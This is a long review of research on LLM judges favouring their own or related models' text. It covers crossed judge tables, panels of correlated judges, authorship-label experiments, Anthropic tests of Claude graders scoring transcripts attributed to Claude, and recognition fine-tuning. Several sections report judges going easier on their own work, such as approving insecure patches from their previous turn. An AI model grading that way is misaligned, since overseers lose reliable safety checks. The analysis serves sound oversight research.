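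| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 (English) | −7.0 | Shortest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (other languages) | +7.6 | Shortest or close to it |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude 3 Opus (English) | +6.3 | Second shortest |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Itself (other languages) | −3.2 | Varies by language |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3-70B (English) | +5.3 | Longest |

GPT-4o-mini favours itself but favours GPT-4 less than the controls do, which would be unexpected if its bias extended to the whole GPT family. A preference for longer answers could explain this. In English, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 14.5 points more often than people did, the six controls averaged 6.5 points more often, and GPT-5 chose it 4.4 points less often. Based on length alone, GPT-5 should favour GPT-4's short English answers and GPT-4o-mini should not, which matches the results. Similarly, Llama-3.3-70B preferred long answers more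 than the controls did, and Llama-3-70B wrote the longest answers in English.

The Claude results don't fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured long answers more than people did, by 9.4 points in English, yet it favoured two Claude models that wrote short ones. Its surplus is therefore better evidence of a family bias than the larger GPT figures, although another feature of the Claude models' style could still explain it.

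### Overrating siblings on questions with known answers

An answer key gives a firmer standard than people or other judges. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of unsolved questions, so it needed judges that could screen answers without a key. The researchers first tested their judges on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with known answers. Five models answered the questions and judged one another's answers, and the researchers subtracted the share of answers that were right from the share each judge accepted.

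All the judges accepted too many answers, but in different patterns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated every model, which is mostly leniency in the formula's terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated itself far more than the others. OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 overrated themselves and one another, and the stronger o3 did so less than o3-mini.

The answer key controls for real differences in quality, but models from the same family may also make the same mistakes. If o3 and o4-mini both give the same wrong answer, o3 will accept it from o4-mini for the same reason it gave that answer itself, even if it doesn't recognise o4-mini's style. The same-answer proxies that Roytburg and colleagues used would help to distinguish shared mistakes from a preference for the writing of a model in the same family.

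Nie and colleagues then had o3 judge each answer in three stages. It first guessed the question from the answer and compared its guess with the real question, then checked the facts and logic, then judged whether the answer was correct. At each stage, o3 had to approve the answer in three separate judgments. This removed most of the overrating, including the favouritism towards OpenAI models.

Part of the improvement comes from greater strictness. On a sample of 500 answers, o3 with a simple prompt accepted about 3.8 times as many answers as were correct, while the three-stage version accepted about 1.1 times as many. But only 31% of the answers the three-stage version accepted were correct, so a ratio near 1 doesn't mean the judge accepted the right answers.

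### What a panel of judges adds

If each judge favours its own family, a natural remedy is to let judges from several families vote. Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024 replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. According to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), those panels outperformed single large judges across six datasets.

A panel reduces a family surplus but doesn't remove it. In the invented example, the average of the three judges puts A ahead by 0.57 points, which is much better than judge A's 1.0 but still nearly twice neutral judge C's 0.3. Excluding judges from scoring the texts of related writers would work better, but different judges would then score different texts, and researchers would have to correct for differences in the judges' severity.

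Panels should also average out ordinary mistakes, provided the judges make different ones. If nine judges were each right about two times in three and erred independently, their majority would be right about 86% of the time on a question with two options.

### Judges from different families make the same mistakes

A standard formula turns the correlation between judges' errors into a number of independent votes. Give each judge a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct verdict, and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' lists. With *k* judges whose errors vary by σ², the variance of their average is

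$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges would be worth only 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on natural language inference, where the judge says whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict.

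Every judge is more likely to fail on harder questions. Kohli allowed for this by grouping the items by how much the human labels disagreed, and difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since items can be hard for models and easy for people. A third of the items also came from those on which people disagreed most. If 55 people chose one label and 45 the other, nine judges that side with the 45 count as nine errors, though they may only share a defensible reading.

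Results on other tasks are similar. Kohli found that the same nine judges provided 2.0 effective votes on *RewardBench*, a set of answer pairs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 effective votes for ten open-weight judges, and warns against counting their 1,000 votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes.

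The evidence is mixed on how much of the judges' shared error comes from belonging to the same model family. *SynthAVE* found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Even if every judge came from a different family, a correlation of 0.34 would make the panel equivalent to at most 2.9 independent votes, however many judges it had. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a family contrast of 0.19 on one dataset, UltraFeedback, but concluded that family doesn't simply explain the shared errors. Mikhailov and colleagues found that pairs of judges from the same family agreed barely more than other pairs, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.30 against 0.29.

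These results probably differ in part because the papers compare different sets of judges. *SynthAVE* counts different prompts to related models as separate judges, which probably raises the correlation within families. In *PRIMEAPE*, a family can include both a strong judge and a small one that often failed to give a valid verdict, which may lower it. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which are closely related and the same size, agreed far more, at 0.64. Ability also seems to affect agreement across families. The five best judges in *PRIMEAPE* agreed with one another more than with people (0.46 against 0.28), and when one of them was wrong, another was wrong too 69% of the time, against 38% overall. Each pair had only one human annotator, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the annotator's.

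A panel is more useful when no one knows which single judge is best. On Kohli's main dataset, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two others, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In *PRIMEAPE*, the majority vote of the top five judges was also slightly less accurate than the best one, but *SynthAVE*'s panel beat each of its members. It is hard to identify the best judge, however, without checking all of them against correct labels. The average judge on Kohli's main dataset was right about 67.5% of the time, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random.

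### Where a family surplus could come from

Correlated errors can also distort the results of a crossed table. If judges A and C learned from similar text and both score the same flaws in A's writing too generously, the calculation counts their shared mistake as quality, and A's surplus comes out too small. Agreement from a judge in another family therefore doesn't prove that a text is good, whether that judge is grading a benchmark or supplying rewards for another model's training. For questions that have an answer key, scoring against the key avoids this problem.

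If a surplus remains, it is specific to a pairing of judge and writer, and it could have several causes. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have different weights, but the first may favour the second because both learned from the same data, because people with the same tastes rated their answers during training, or because text from the older model ended up in the newer one's training set. When a model judges itself, bias could also transfer through the shared weights. All of these causes would produce the same surplus in the same cell of the table, so adding more judges would measure the surplus more precisely but wouldn't identify its cause.

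## Judging the same text under a different author

In blind judging and crossed comparisons, changing the author also changes the text. Rewording an answer to disguise its author changes the text too. Experimenters can instead keep the text fixed and change only the attribution, which is the information in the prompt, stated or implied, about who wrote it. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reversed the author labels in one of their experiments, and two studies from 2026 focused on attribution.

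### The true author and the claimed author

The full design has four conditions. A judge scores some of its own text and some text by other models. Each text appears once with a label saying that the judge wrote it and once with a label saying that another model did, so half the labels are false. Chae and colleagues obtained these averages from ten judges, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Label says "your own" | Label says "another language model" |
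|---|---|---|
| The judge's own work | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model's work | 4.91 | 4.48 |

To separate the influences, write each score as

$$S = \mu + a\,T + \ell\,C + i\,TC$$

where *T* is 1 if the judge really produced the work, and *C* is 1 if the label claims it did. The label effect ℓ compares the two scores for another model's work, 4.91 − 4.48 = 0.43. The text effect *a* compares the two kinds of work under the label "another language model", 4.50 − 4.48 = 0.02. The interaction *i* is the extra effect of the label on the judge's own work, which here is (4.92 − 4.50) − (4.91 − 4.48) = −0.01.

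Properties of the text itself, such as its quality or familiar wording, fall under *a* and cancel out of ℓ, because the same text gets both labels. A positive interaction would mean that the self-label has a larger advantage over the other-label on text the judge really wrote. That could happen if the judge recognises other models' text and discounts the false self-label. The four conditions can't show whether self-labels raise scores or other-labels lower them, so researchers also need a score for the same text with no label.

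### Story ingredients instead of prose

A false label is less convincing if the writing style reveals the real author, so Chae and colleagues had their judges score lists of ready-made sentences instead of stories written by the models. The lists came from a pool of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or stylistic feature of a story. Ten models from nine developers each picked 20 sentences as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. The judges saw only the 20 sentences in each list, in random order.

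The models had different preferences. A simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, identified the model behind each selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It was right for all 30 selections by GPT-5.5 but only 3 of the 30 by Mistral Large 3, whose choices were close to random.

In the first experiment, all ten models judged all 300 selections blind, three times each. They scored originality, coherence, how much the elements depended on one another, and whether the story had a point worth telling. Seven models gave their own selections a higher average score than the others. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than the others. But nearly every judge gave Kimi's selections high scores, so Kimi may have scored them higher because they were better.

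To correct for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a regression that accounted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. Judges still gave their own work a bonus of 0.181 points. The researchers then excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given at least 81% of their ratings on each dimension to two neighbouring scores. The bonus fell to 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

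The judges with the least variation in their scores could produce an apparent bias. Suppose a judge gives almost everything 5.5, including its own weak selections. The regression assumes that every judge marks down weak work, so it counts the missing penalty as favouritism. The model that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used would handle this better, because it estimates how strongly each judge responds to quality.

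Chae and colleagues also ran the regression on all ten judges with self-preference allowed to differ between them. The average bonus was again 0.181, but its interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the bonus varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41. So the experiment found no self-preference common to all the judges, though some may still have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down.

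They argue that the result also counts against Wataoka and colleagues' familiarity explanation, since a judge's own choices should be the most familiar to it. This seems too strong, because that explanation concerns wording. The judge had written none of the sentences and saw them in shuffled order, so the experiment mostly removed familiar wording rather than testing its effect.

### Adding the labels

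For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's own selections with selections by another model that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind round. The overall scores in a pair could differ by at most 0.25 points, and the scores on each dimension by at most one. This gave 40 pairs for each judge. The judge then saw each selection separately, with one of the two labels in the opening sentence of the prompt.

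The averages in the table above come from this experiment. The label shifted scores on all four dimensions, most for originality (0.53 points) and how far the elements depended on one another (0.57). The true author made almost no difference, but this is weak evidence about self-preference because the pairs contained only selections that the judge had already rated alike. The result confirms that the matching worked. Evidence on the text effect has to come from the blind experiment.

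Chae and colleagues then compared the labelled scores with the earlier blind ones:

| Judge | Change with self-label | Change with other-label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges scored selections higher under the self-label than under the other-label. For six of them, including the first two in the table, the self-label raised scores and the other-label lowered them. On average across the judges, the self-label added 0.15 points and the other-label subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap came from the other-label.

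That split is less certain than the gap itself. The labelled prompt printed in the paper also includes a statement, missing from the blind prompt, that the selection was meant to be the most useful for a single story. The labels also differ in more than one way, since only one mentions a language model. A third label, such as "a human writer's selection", would show whether judges mark down only other language models or anyone other than themselves.

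The label effect also appeared with ordinary text. In a smaller experiment, the ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them all to even out their style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self-label raised overall scores by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, left expected effectiveness about the same, and lowered feasibility by 0.12. The self-label may make a judge describe the work as more daring and less practical, since a judge that simply favoured anything labelled as its own would presumably have raised feasibility too.

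### A model reviewing what it has just done

In practice, a model often gets no label. A coding assistant writes a patch, and the user then asks in the same conversation whether it is safe to merge. The patch is in the assistant's own message, which implies that the model wrote it. Khullar and colleagues compare three ways of asking for such a rating:

- In a *fresh context*, the user presents the patch in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
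- In the *previous-turn* format, the patch is in the assistant's last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the *same-turn* format, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

The researchers use the term self-attribution bias for cases where a model rates an action as more correct or less risky in the second or third format than in a fresh context. They also varied the true author. In *on-policy* tests, the model rated actions it had generated itself. In *off-policy* tests, it rated fixed examples from another source, which the researchers had inserted into the conversation as if the model had written them. Varying both the true author and the layout of the conversation makes another two-by-two design, with the layout replacing the label.

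The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real software issues in the SWE-bench benchmark and rated the patches from 0 to 10, while the benchmark's tests determined which patches worked. For code risk, the researchers planted code comments that encouraged insecure solutions and kept the patches where the model had followed those comments. Other tests used phishing emails, leaks of confidential documents, ethical essays and multiple-choice questions.

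To measure how well ratings separate good patches from bad ones, Khullar and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(r_{\text{pass}} > r_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(r_{\text{pass}} = r_{\text{fail}})$$

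A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Patches | Fresh context | Same turn | Previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own (on-policy) | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Another source's (off-policy) | n/a | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In a fresh context, the ratings put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order. In the same-turn format, this rose to eleven. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding one point to every patch would have left it unchanged. It fell because the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. (A uniform rise would also cause trouble for a developer who merges everything above a fixed score.)

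The paper is inconsistent about which judge these figures describe. According to the main text, they all describe Claude Sonnet 4, but according to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, some of the difference between the two rows could be due to the change of judge. The crossed comparisons of judges and writers are better evidence, and in those the ratings rise mostly when a model judges its own work.

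In one setting, the bias made a judge five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the rating followed its own turn. Extreme shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently help.

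### Why fixed examples can miss the bias

Suppose a developer wants a model to check its own patches through a follow-up question. To test this, the developer collects a few hundred patches by various authors, inserts each one as the assistant's last message, and asks for a rating. The AUROC is 0.99, so the developer picks a cut-off that catches nearly all the bad patches. In deployment, the question and layout are the same, but the model wrote the patches itself. Its AUROC falls to 0.92, and more bad patches score above the cut-off.

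The bias sometimes appears even with fixed examples. In the phishing and computer-use scenarios, models rated actions as less risky when the actions appeared in what looked like their own earlier turn, even though they hadn't generated them. When the conversation implied that they had written an essay that was actually someone else's, three of the ten models rated it more leniently and seven rated it more harshly. The size and direction of the off-policy effect seem to depend on the task and the model.

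It is still unclear why a model gives its own patches special treatment. It may recognise them, or it may favour familiar wording. Khullar and colleagues say their comparison rules out a preference for style because the text is the same in every format, but perplexity also depends on the prompt. A model's own patch is probably more predictable directly after the request that led to it than inside a user's message in a new conversation, and this difference should be smaller for another model's patch. Familiar wording could therefore produce the same pattern as recognition. Renaming the variables in the model's own patch, without changing what the code does, would help to separate the two explanations.

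In these experiments, the assistant role influences the evaluator role through the conversation, not the weights. Moving the patch to a fresh context removes this influence, but it would not remove a bias that training had put into the weights.

### When does a stated author matter?

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit statements of authorship. In a fresh context, they told the model that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or said nothing about the author. Average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, and the team concluded that such statements do not reliably produce the bias. Chae and colleagues, however, found that explicit statements alone shifted scores.

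The two sets of numbers are closer than the conclusions.

| Material | Shift from stating the author | As a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Story selections (Chae and colleagues) | 0.43 points on a scale of 1 to 7 | 7% |
| Research proposals, overall score (Chae and colleagues) | 0.20 points on a scale of 1 to 10 | 2% |
| Insecure patches (Khullar and colleagues) | Typically within 0.5 points on a scale of 0 to 10 | Up to 5% |

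The shift that Chae and colleagues found for research proposals is well under the half-point that Khullar and colleagues treat as negligible. Chae and colleagues used thousands of repeated ratings to detect a small average shift, while Khullar and colleagues were comparing the effect of wording with the much larger effect of the conversation. However, the half-point is only a spread between versions, so it could come from self-labels raising scores, lowering them, or doing either depending on the model.

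The tasks also differ in how much an author's name can affect the ratings. The originality of 20 story ingredients has no correct score, so a judge may rely on other information in the prompt, including the author's name. An insecure patch contains a specific flaw that the judge can find, and if all the patches are clearly dangerous, their ratings will be near one end of the scale whoever is named as the author. The results give this some support, since labels affected ratings of originality more than coherence, and novelty more than expected effectiveness.

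The wording of the labels may also contribute. Chae and colleagues compare "your own selection" with "another language model" and find that much of the gap comes from the second phrase. They cite a 2025 study by Marioriyad and colleagues in which judges preferred text labelled as an expert's to text labelled as a human's, and ranked text labelled as a language model's below both. Labels can evidently change scores even when they don't refer to the judge.

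Reanalysing Khullar and colleagues' existing ratings would settle part of this. For each patch, one could subtract the rating under "another model wrote this" from the rating under "you wrote this", then average the differences and compute a confidence interval. A small but consistent gap would mean that the disagreement between the studies is mainly about what counts as a large effect.

If there is no gap, the next step would be to test the same judges with the same two phrases on patches with obvious flaws, patches with subtle flaws, and story selections. If the label effect depends on ambiguity, it should grow across the three in that order. Placing another model's story selection in the judge's own previous turn would also show whether the conversation has an effect beyond the label's.

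### Labels that name a real model

Many experiments label texts with real model names instead of "your own", so the models' reputations can affect the scores. According to Chae and colleagues, Saraf and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges of blog posts in 2025. The posts had no author's name, the true name, or one of two false names. The label "Claude" raised scores across the judges, and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to mark itself down, although each responded to the labels much as the other judges did.

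The crossed table from the previous section can correct for reputation if its columns list the claimed authors instead of the true ones. In an invented example, the label "Claude" adds 0.6 points to a text's score when Claude is the judge, and 0.5 and 0.3 points with two other judges. The other judges' average puts the effect of reputation at about 0.4 points, which leaves 0.2 for self-preference. As before, this assumes that the other judges have no particular bias for or against Claude.

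Chae and colleagues also object that the blog posts differed in style and quality. These differences cancel out when the same post appears under several names, so they don't undermine the label effect. They matter more if the judge can tell who wrote a post, because it may then ignore a false name.

### Claude grading transcripts attributed to Claude

Anthropic has a practical reason to run this kind of test because it uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the risk that a grader might be lenient with a transcript because it recognises the model as itself or a close relative. In the test, a weaker Haiku-class model generates transcripts of an AI agent at work, including some in which the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions.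 The grader is told that either Claude or another frontier model produced the transcript, then scores how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale. The measure of bias is the difference between the average scores under the two labels.

Anthropic chose graders that had not generated any of the transcripts, so that a grader's ability to recognise its own work would not affect the result. In the two-by-two design, the test uses only the row for another model's text, so it measures only the label effect.

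Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, and Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured them in three of four versions of the test. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had a bias of less than 0.2 points. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had a bias below 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

In the four versions described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the prompt either tells the grader that it is Claude or leaves this out, and the grader either reasons before scoring or answers at once. Opus 4.8 had no measurable bias in any version. Opus 4.7 had a small but significant bias, which reached 0.4 points, or 4% of the scale, in one version. Chae and colleagues found a similar gap between their two labels for the same model (0.30 points on a six-point range, or 5%), though the tasks have little in common. Anthropic has kept testing for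 such biases. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a self-preference evaluation, and the *System Card* (2026) for their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, has a section on "self-recognition bias".

As in the study by Saraf and colleagues, reputation could explain the effect of the label. A grader might score transcripts labelled "Claude" as safer because it has learned that Claude models are generally safe. Running the test with GPT and Gemini graders would show how much of the effect is due to reputation. Telling the grader that it is Claude is another check, because the transcript, the label and Claude's reputation all stay the same. Haiku 4.5's favouritism was strongest with this reminder, which suggests that at least some of it depended on the grader connecting the label to itself.

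An experimenter could take this further by giving the judge a false identity, for example by telling a GPT model that it is Claude. If the model then favoured text labelled "Claude" over text labelled "GPT", its preference would depend on the identity in the prompt rather than the one in its weights. The main confound is that the model may role-play, imitating how it expects Claude to grade, including how strictly. Measuring the difference in scores between two labels, as Anthropic does, cancels out a change in overall strictness, but not favouritism that the model imitates because it expects it from Claude.

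Opus 4.8's result is reassuring about explicit labels. In that test, Anthropic's graders read fixed transcripts by another model, with the author stated in the prompt. A model that shows no bias there could still be too lenient when a user asks it to review an action from its own previous turn, which is the situation in which Khullar and colleagues found the largest effects.

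## Training a model to recognise its own text, then testing it as a judge

A label, or a text's place in the conversation, can suggest to a judge that it wrote the text. Training can have a similar effect without any change to the judging prompt. The experimenter fine-tunes a model to recognise its own text, then asks it which texts are best. If the model ranks its own text higher than it did before fine-tuning, the weight changes from learning recognition have also affected its judging.

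Panickssery and colleagues introduced this design in 2024 to find out whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it, or whether recognition and preference merely occur together.

### Fine-tuning on pairs of news summaries

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Summaries are one sentence long in XSUM and three or four lines long in CNN/DailyMail. The datasets also supplied human summaries.

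GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 was fine-tuned to identify its own summary of an article, answering "1" or "2" when given that summary and one by another model or a person. The largest training sets covered 500 articles from one dataset. The researchers kept the other 500 for testing and used summaries that the models had written before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning could change the judge but not the summaries.

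The researchers then asked the trained model, in separate prompts, which of two summaries it had written and which it preferred. Each score is the probability the model gave its own summary, averaged over both orders of the two summaries, so 0.5 means it leaned towards neither.

Training GPT-3.5 on 500 XSUM articles raised its recognition score on the other XSUM articles from 0.54 to 0.90 and its preference score from 0.58 to 0.90. Training on CNN/DailyMail also raised the XSUM scores, to 0.76 for recognition and 0.79 for preference. Across the trained models, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

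GPT-3.5 may have learned in large part to spot human writing. The researchers also showed it XSUM summaries one at a time and asked whether it had written each one. After the XSUM training, its recognition score against human summaries rose from 0.58 to 0.78, but its score against GPT-4's summaries rose only from 0.50 to 0.52.

The results for Llama 2 are harder to interpret. The paper reports that Llama 2 reached over 90% accuracy after 500 examples, but its detailed recognition scores range from 0.45 to 0.79. Some of the other scores can't be right as described. A copy of Llama 2 that had learned to always answer "1" has a recognition score of 0.95 on CNN/DailyMail, although its choice changed with the order of the summaries in 98% of pairs. When its choice changes, the probabilities it gives its own summary in the two orders can't average more than 0.75.

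### Control tasks that also changed preference

As controls, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the one with the more readable Flesch-Kincaid score, which is based on word and sentence length. They also trained copies to always answer "1" or to answer randomly. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores when the training and test articles came from the same dataset.

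| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no fine-tuning) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary, 10 examples | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Its own summary, 500 examples | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer summary | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
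| The more readable summary | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The control copies show the same linear relationship between recognition and preference as the copies trained on recognition. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that this relationship isn't a side effect of the fine-tuning.

But the table also supports a less interesting explanation, that training taught the model to pick one kind of summary whatever the question. On CNN/DailyMail, training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer summary cut its recognition score to 0.17 and its preference score to 0.19. Presumably the other writers' summaries were usually longer, and the model kept picking them. All the prompts have almost the same wording, with an article, two summaries, and a request to answer "1" or "2", so after a few hundred examples the question at the end may have had little influence on the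 answer.

Correlations on individual pairs don't settle whether the trained model's answers still depend on which question it is asked. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, measures how closely GPT-3.5's confidence that it wrote a summary matches its confidence that it prefers that summary. With 500 training examples, τ rose from 0.41 to 0.74 on XSUM but only from 0.37 to 0.42 on CNN/DailyMail. If the answers no longer depended on the question at all, τ should probably have been high on both datasets.

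In the first version of the paper, Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that if a model uses wordiness as a cue to recognise its own text, training it on length could change both scores, and length would then be part of how recognition works rather than a confounder. This is reasonable, but we can't tell from the scores whether a length-trained model takes the longer summaries to be its own or has just learned to pick them.

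The controls also make the size of the transfer uncertain. GPT-3.5 reached a preference score of 0.97 on CNN/DailyMail. Subtracting the control's score leaves 0.78 with the length control and 0.34 with the readability control. Both controls are imperfect because length and readability differ between authors, so training on either one also teaches the model to favour some authors over others.

Panickssery and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had made the models better writers, in which case they might deserve more wins. Some runs had damaged the model's writing so badly that its summaries contained only the characters "1" and "2". With those runs excluded, evaluators gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the old ones, so the writing had not improved. This check does not measure the quality of the original summaries, which are the ones used in the test. People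 who compared 900 pairs preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, a smaller gap than GPT-4's own preferences implied.

The last experiment involved no training. The researchers labelled each summary with its source, either correctly or with the two labels swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with correct labels to 0.32 with swapped ones, and GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4's fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's barely changed on either dataset. The XSUM result shows that a summary's claimed author can outweigh its text, but because the labels named the source, the judge may have been responding to the named model's reputation rather than favouring itself.

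### Recognition training and AlpacaEval rankings

In 2026, St. Amand and colleagues repeated the intervention with newer models and a judging task less similar to the training task. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B with rank-32 LoRA adapters. Each dataset had 100 samples, half written by the model being trained and half by another model. They used 80 samples for training and 20 for validation. Training took only about 100 updates, with 16 samples per update and 20 passes through the data.

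Each run trained the model to recognise its own text in one format. The model saw either a pair of texts or a single text, placed either in the user's message or in what looked like its own earlier turns. Four runs per model used ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and three more used summaries, code or answers to sensitive questions.

The trained models then ranked all the models' answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. A judge's own answers were the ones its model gave before recognition training. The measure of transfer is the average number of places those answers rose from the untrained judge's ranking to the trained judge's.

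Training on ShareGPT pairs placed in the user's message, the format closest to the judging task, produced the largest rises in how models ranked their own answers. GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher, and Qwen 3.0 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts in the user's message produced rises of 0.14 and 0.37 places, respectively. The other formats and kinds of text had weaker and less consistent effects. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower after five of its seven training runs.

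St. Amand and colleagues also asked the trained models directly about quality, using prompts that none of the runs had trained on. The median rise in preference for their own text was 0.25 when the models chose between two texts and 0.07 when they assessed single ones. These results don't match the AlpacaEval rankings well:

| Judge | Average change in own-text preference, pairs | Average change in own-text preference, single texts | AlpacaEval places gained, closest format |
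|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.31 | +0.17 | None overall; lower after five of seven runs |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.76 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | +0.47 | +0.05 | +0.45 |

Llama came to prefer its own text in direct comparisons but not when ranking many answers, while GPT-OSS did nearly the opposite. The preference columns average several training runs, which may explain part of the mismatch. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that Llama's AlpacaEval result may be noise, or that the smallest model could not extend a two-way decision to a ranking. They report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so noise could also explain some of the rises in the other two models.

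They also didn't check whether the rankings became less accurate. A judge that had placed its own answers too low before training might have become fairer.

### Training a model to claim another model's text

Recognition training could raise a model's preference for its own text in at least two ways. The model might learn which text is its own and favour it for that reason, or it might become more sensitive to style in general, which would strengthen any preferences it already had.

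To separate these explanations, St. Amand and colleagues trained some models on false answers. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim that it had written Qwen 3.0 30B's text, and Qwen learned to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B. They used the larger GPT-OSS model because Qwen could too easily tell the 20B version's text from its own. If preference follows perceived authorship, each judge should favour the text it has learned to claim. If training only sharpens a judge's sense of style, there is no reason for its preference to shift to that particular model's text.

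After training on pairs, the models' preferences moved in the predicted direction. GPT-OSS 20B ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher, and Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B's answers 0.33 places higher. On this evidence, perceived authorship explains the shift better than sharper style perception does.

The redirected runs also partly make up for the lack of a control fine-tune on an unrelated task. They have the same size and form as the ordinary runs, and the text the judge favoured changed with the training target. A general effect of fine-tuning could explain this only if it favoured a different model each time. A fuller comparison would report how the judge ranked its own answers after redirected training.

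### Perceived authorship or a liking for the text

However, both kinds of training also reward the model for picking a certain kind of text. GPT-OSS 20B may have learned to pick text that looks like Qwen's, and then kept doing so when the task changed to ranking answers by quality. This explanation predicts the redirected result just as well, and authorship plays no role in it.

Changing the training question would separate the two explanations. GPT-OSS could be trained on pairs of texts, one its own and one by Qwen, to answer "Which text did the other model write?" It would still learn who wrote each text, as in ordinary recognition training, but it would learn to pick Qwen's text instead of its own.

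| Training question | Text the model learns to pick | Prediction if authorship matters | Prediction if picking creates a liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which did you write?", true answers | Its own | Own text rises | Own text rises |
| "Which did you write?", false answers | Qwen's | Qwen's text rises | Qwen's text rises |
| "Which did the other model write?", true answers | Qwen's | Own text rises | Qwen's text rises |

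St. Amand and colleagues ran versions of the experiments in the first two rows, where the explanations predict the same result. Only the experiment in the last row would tell the explanations apart.

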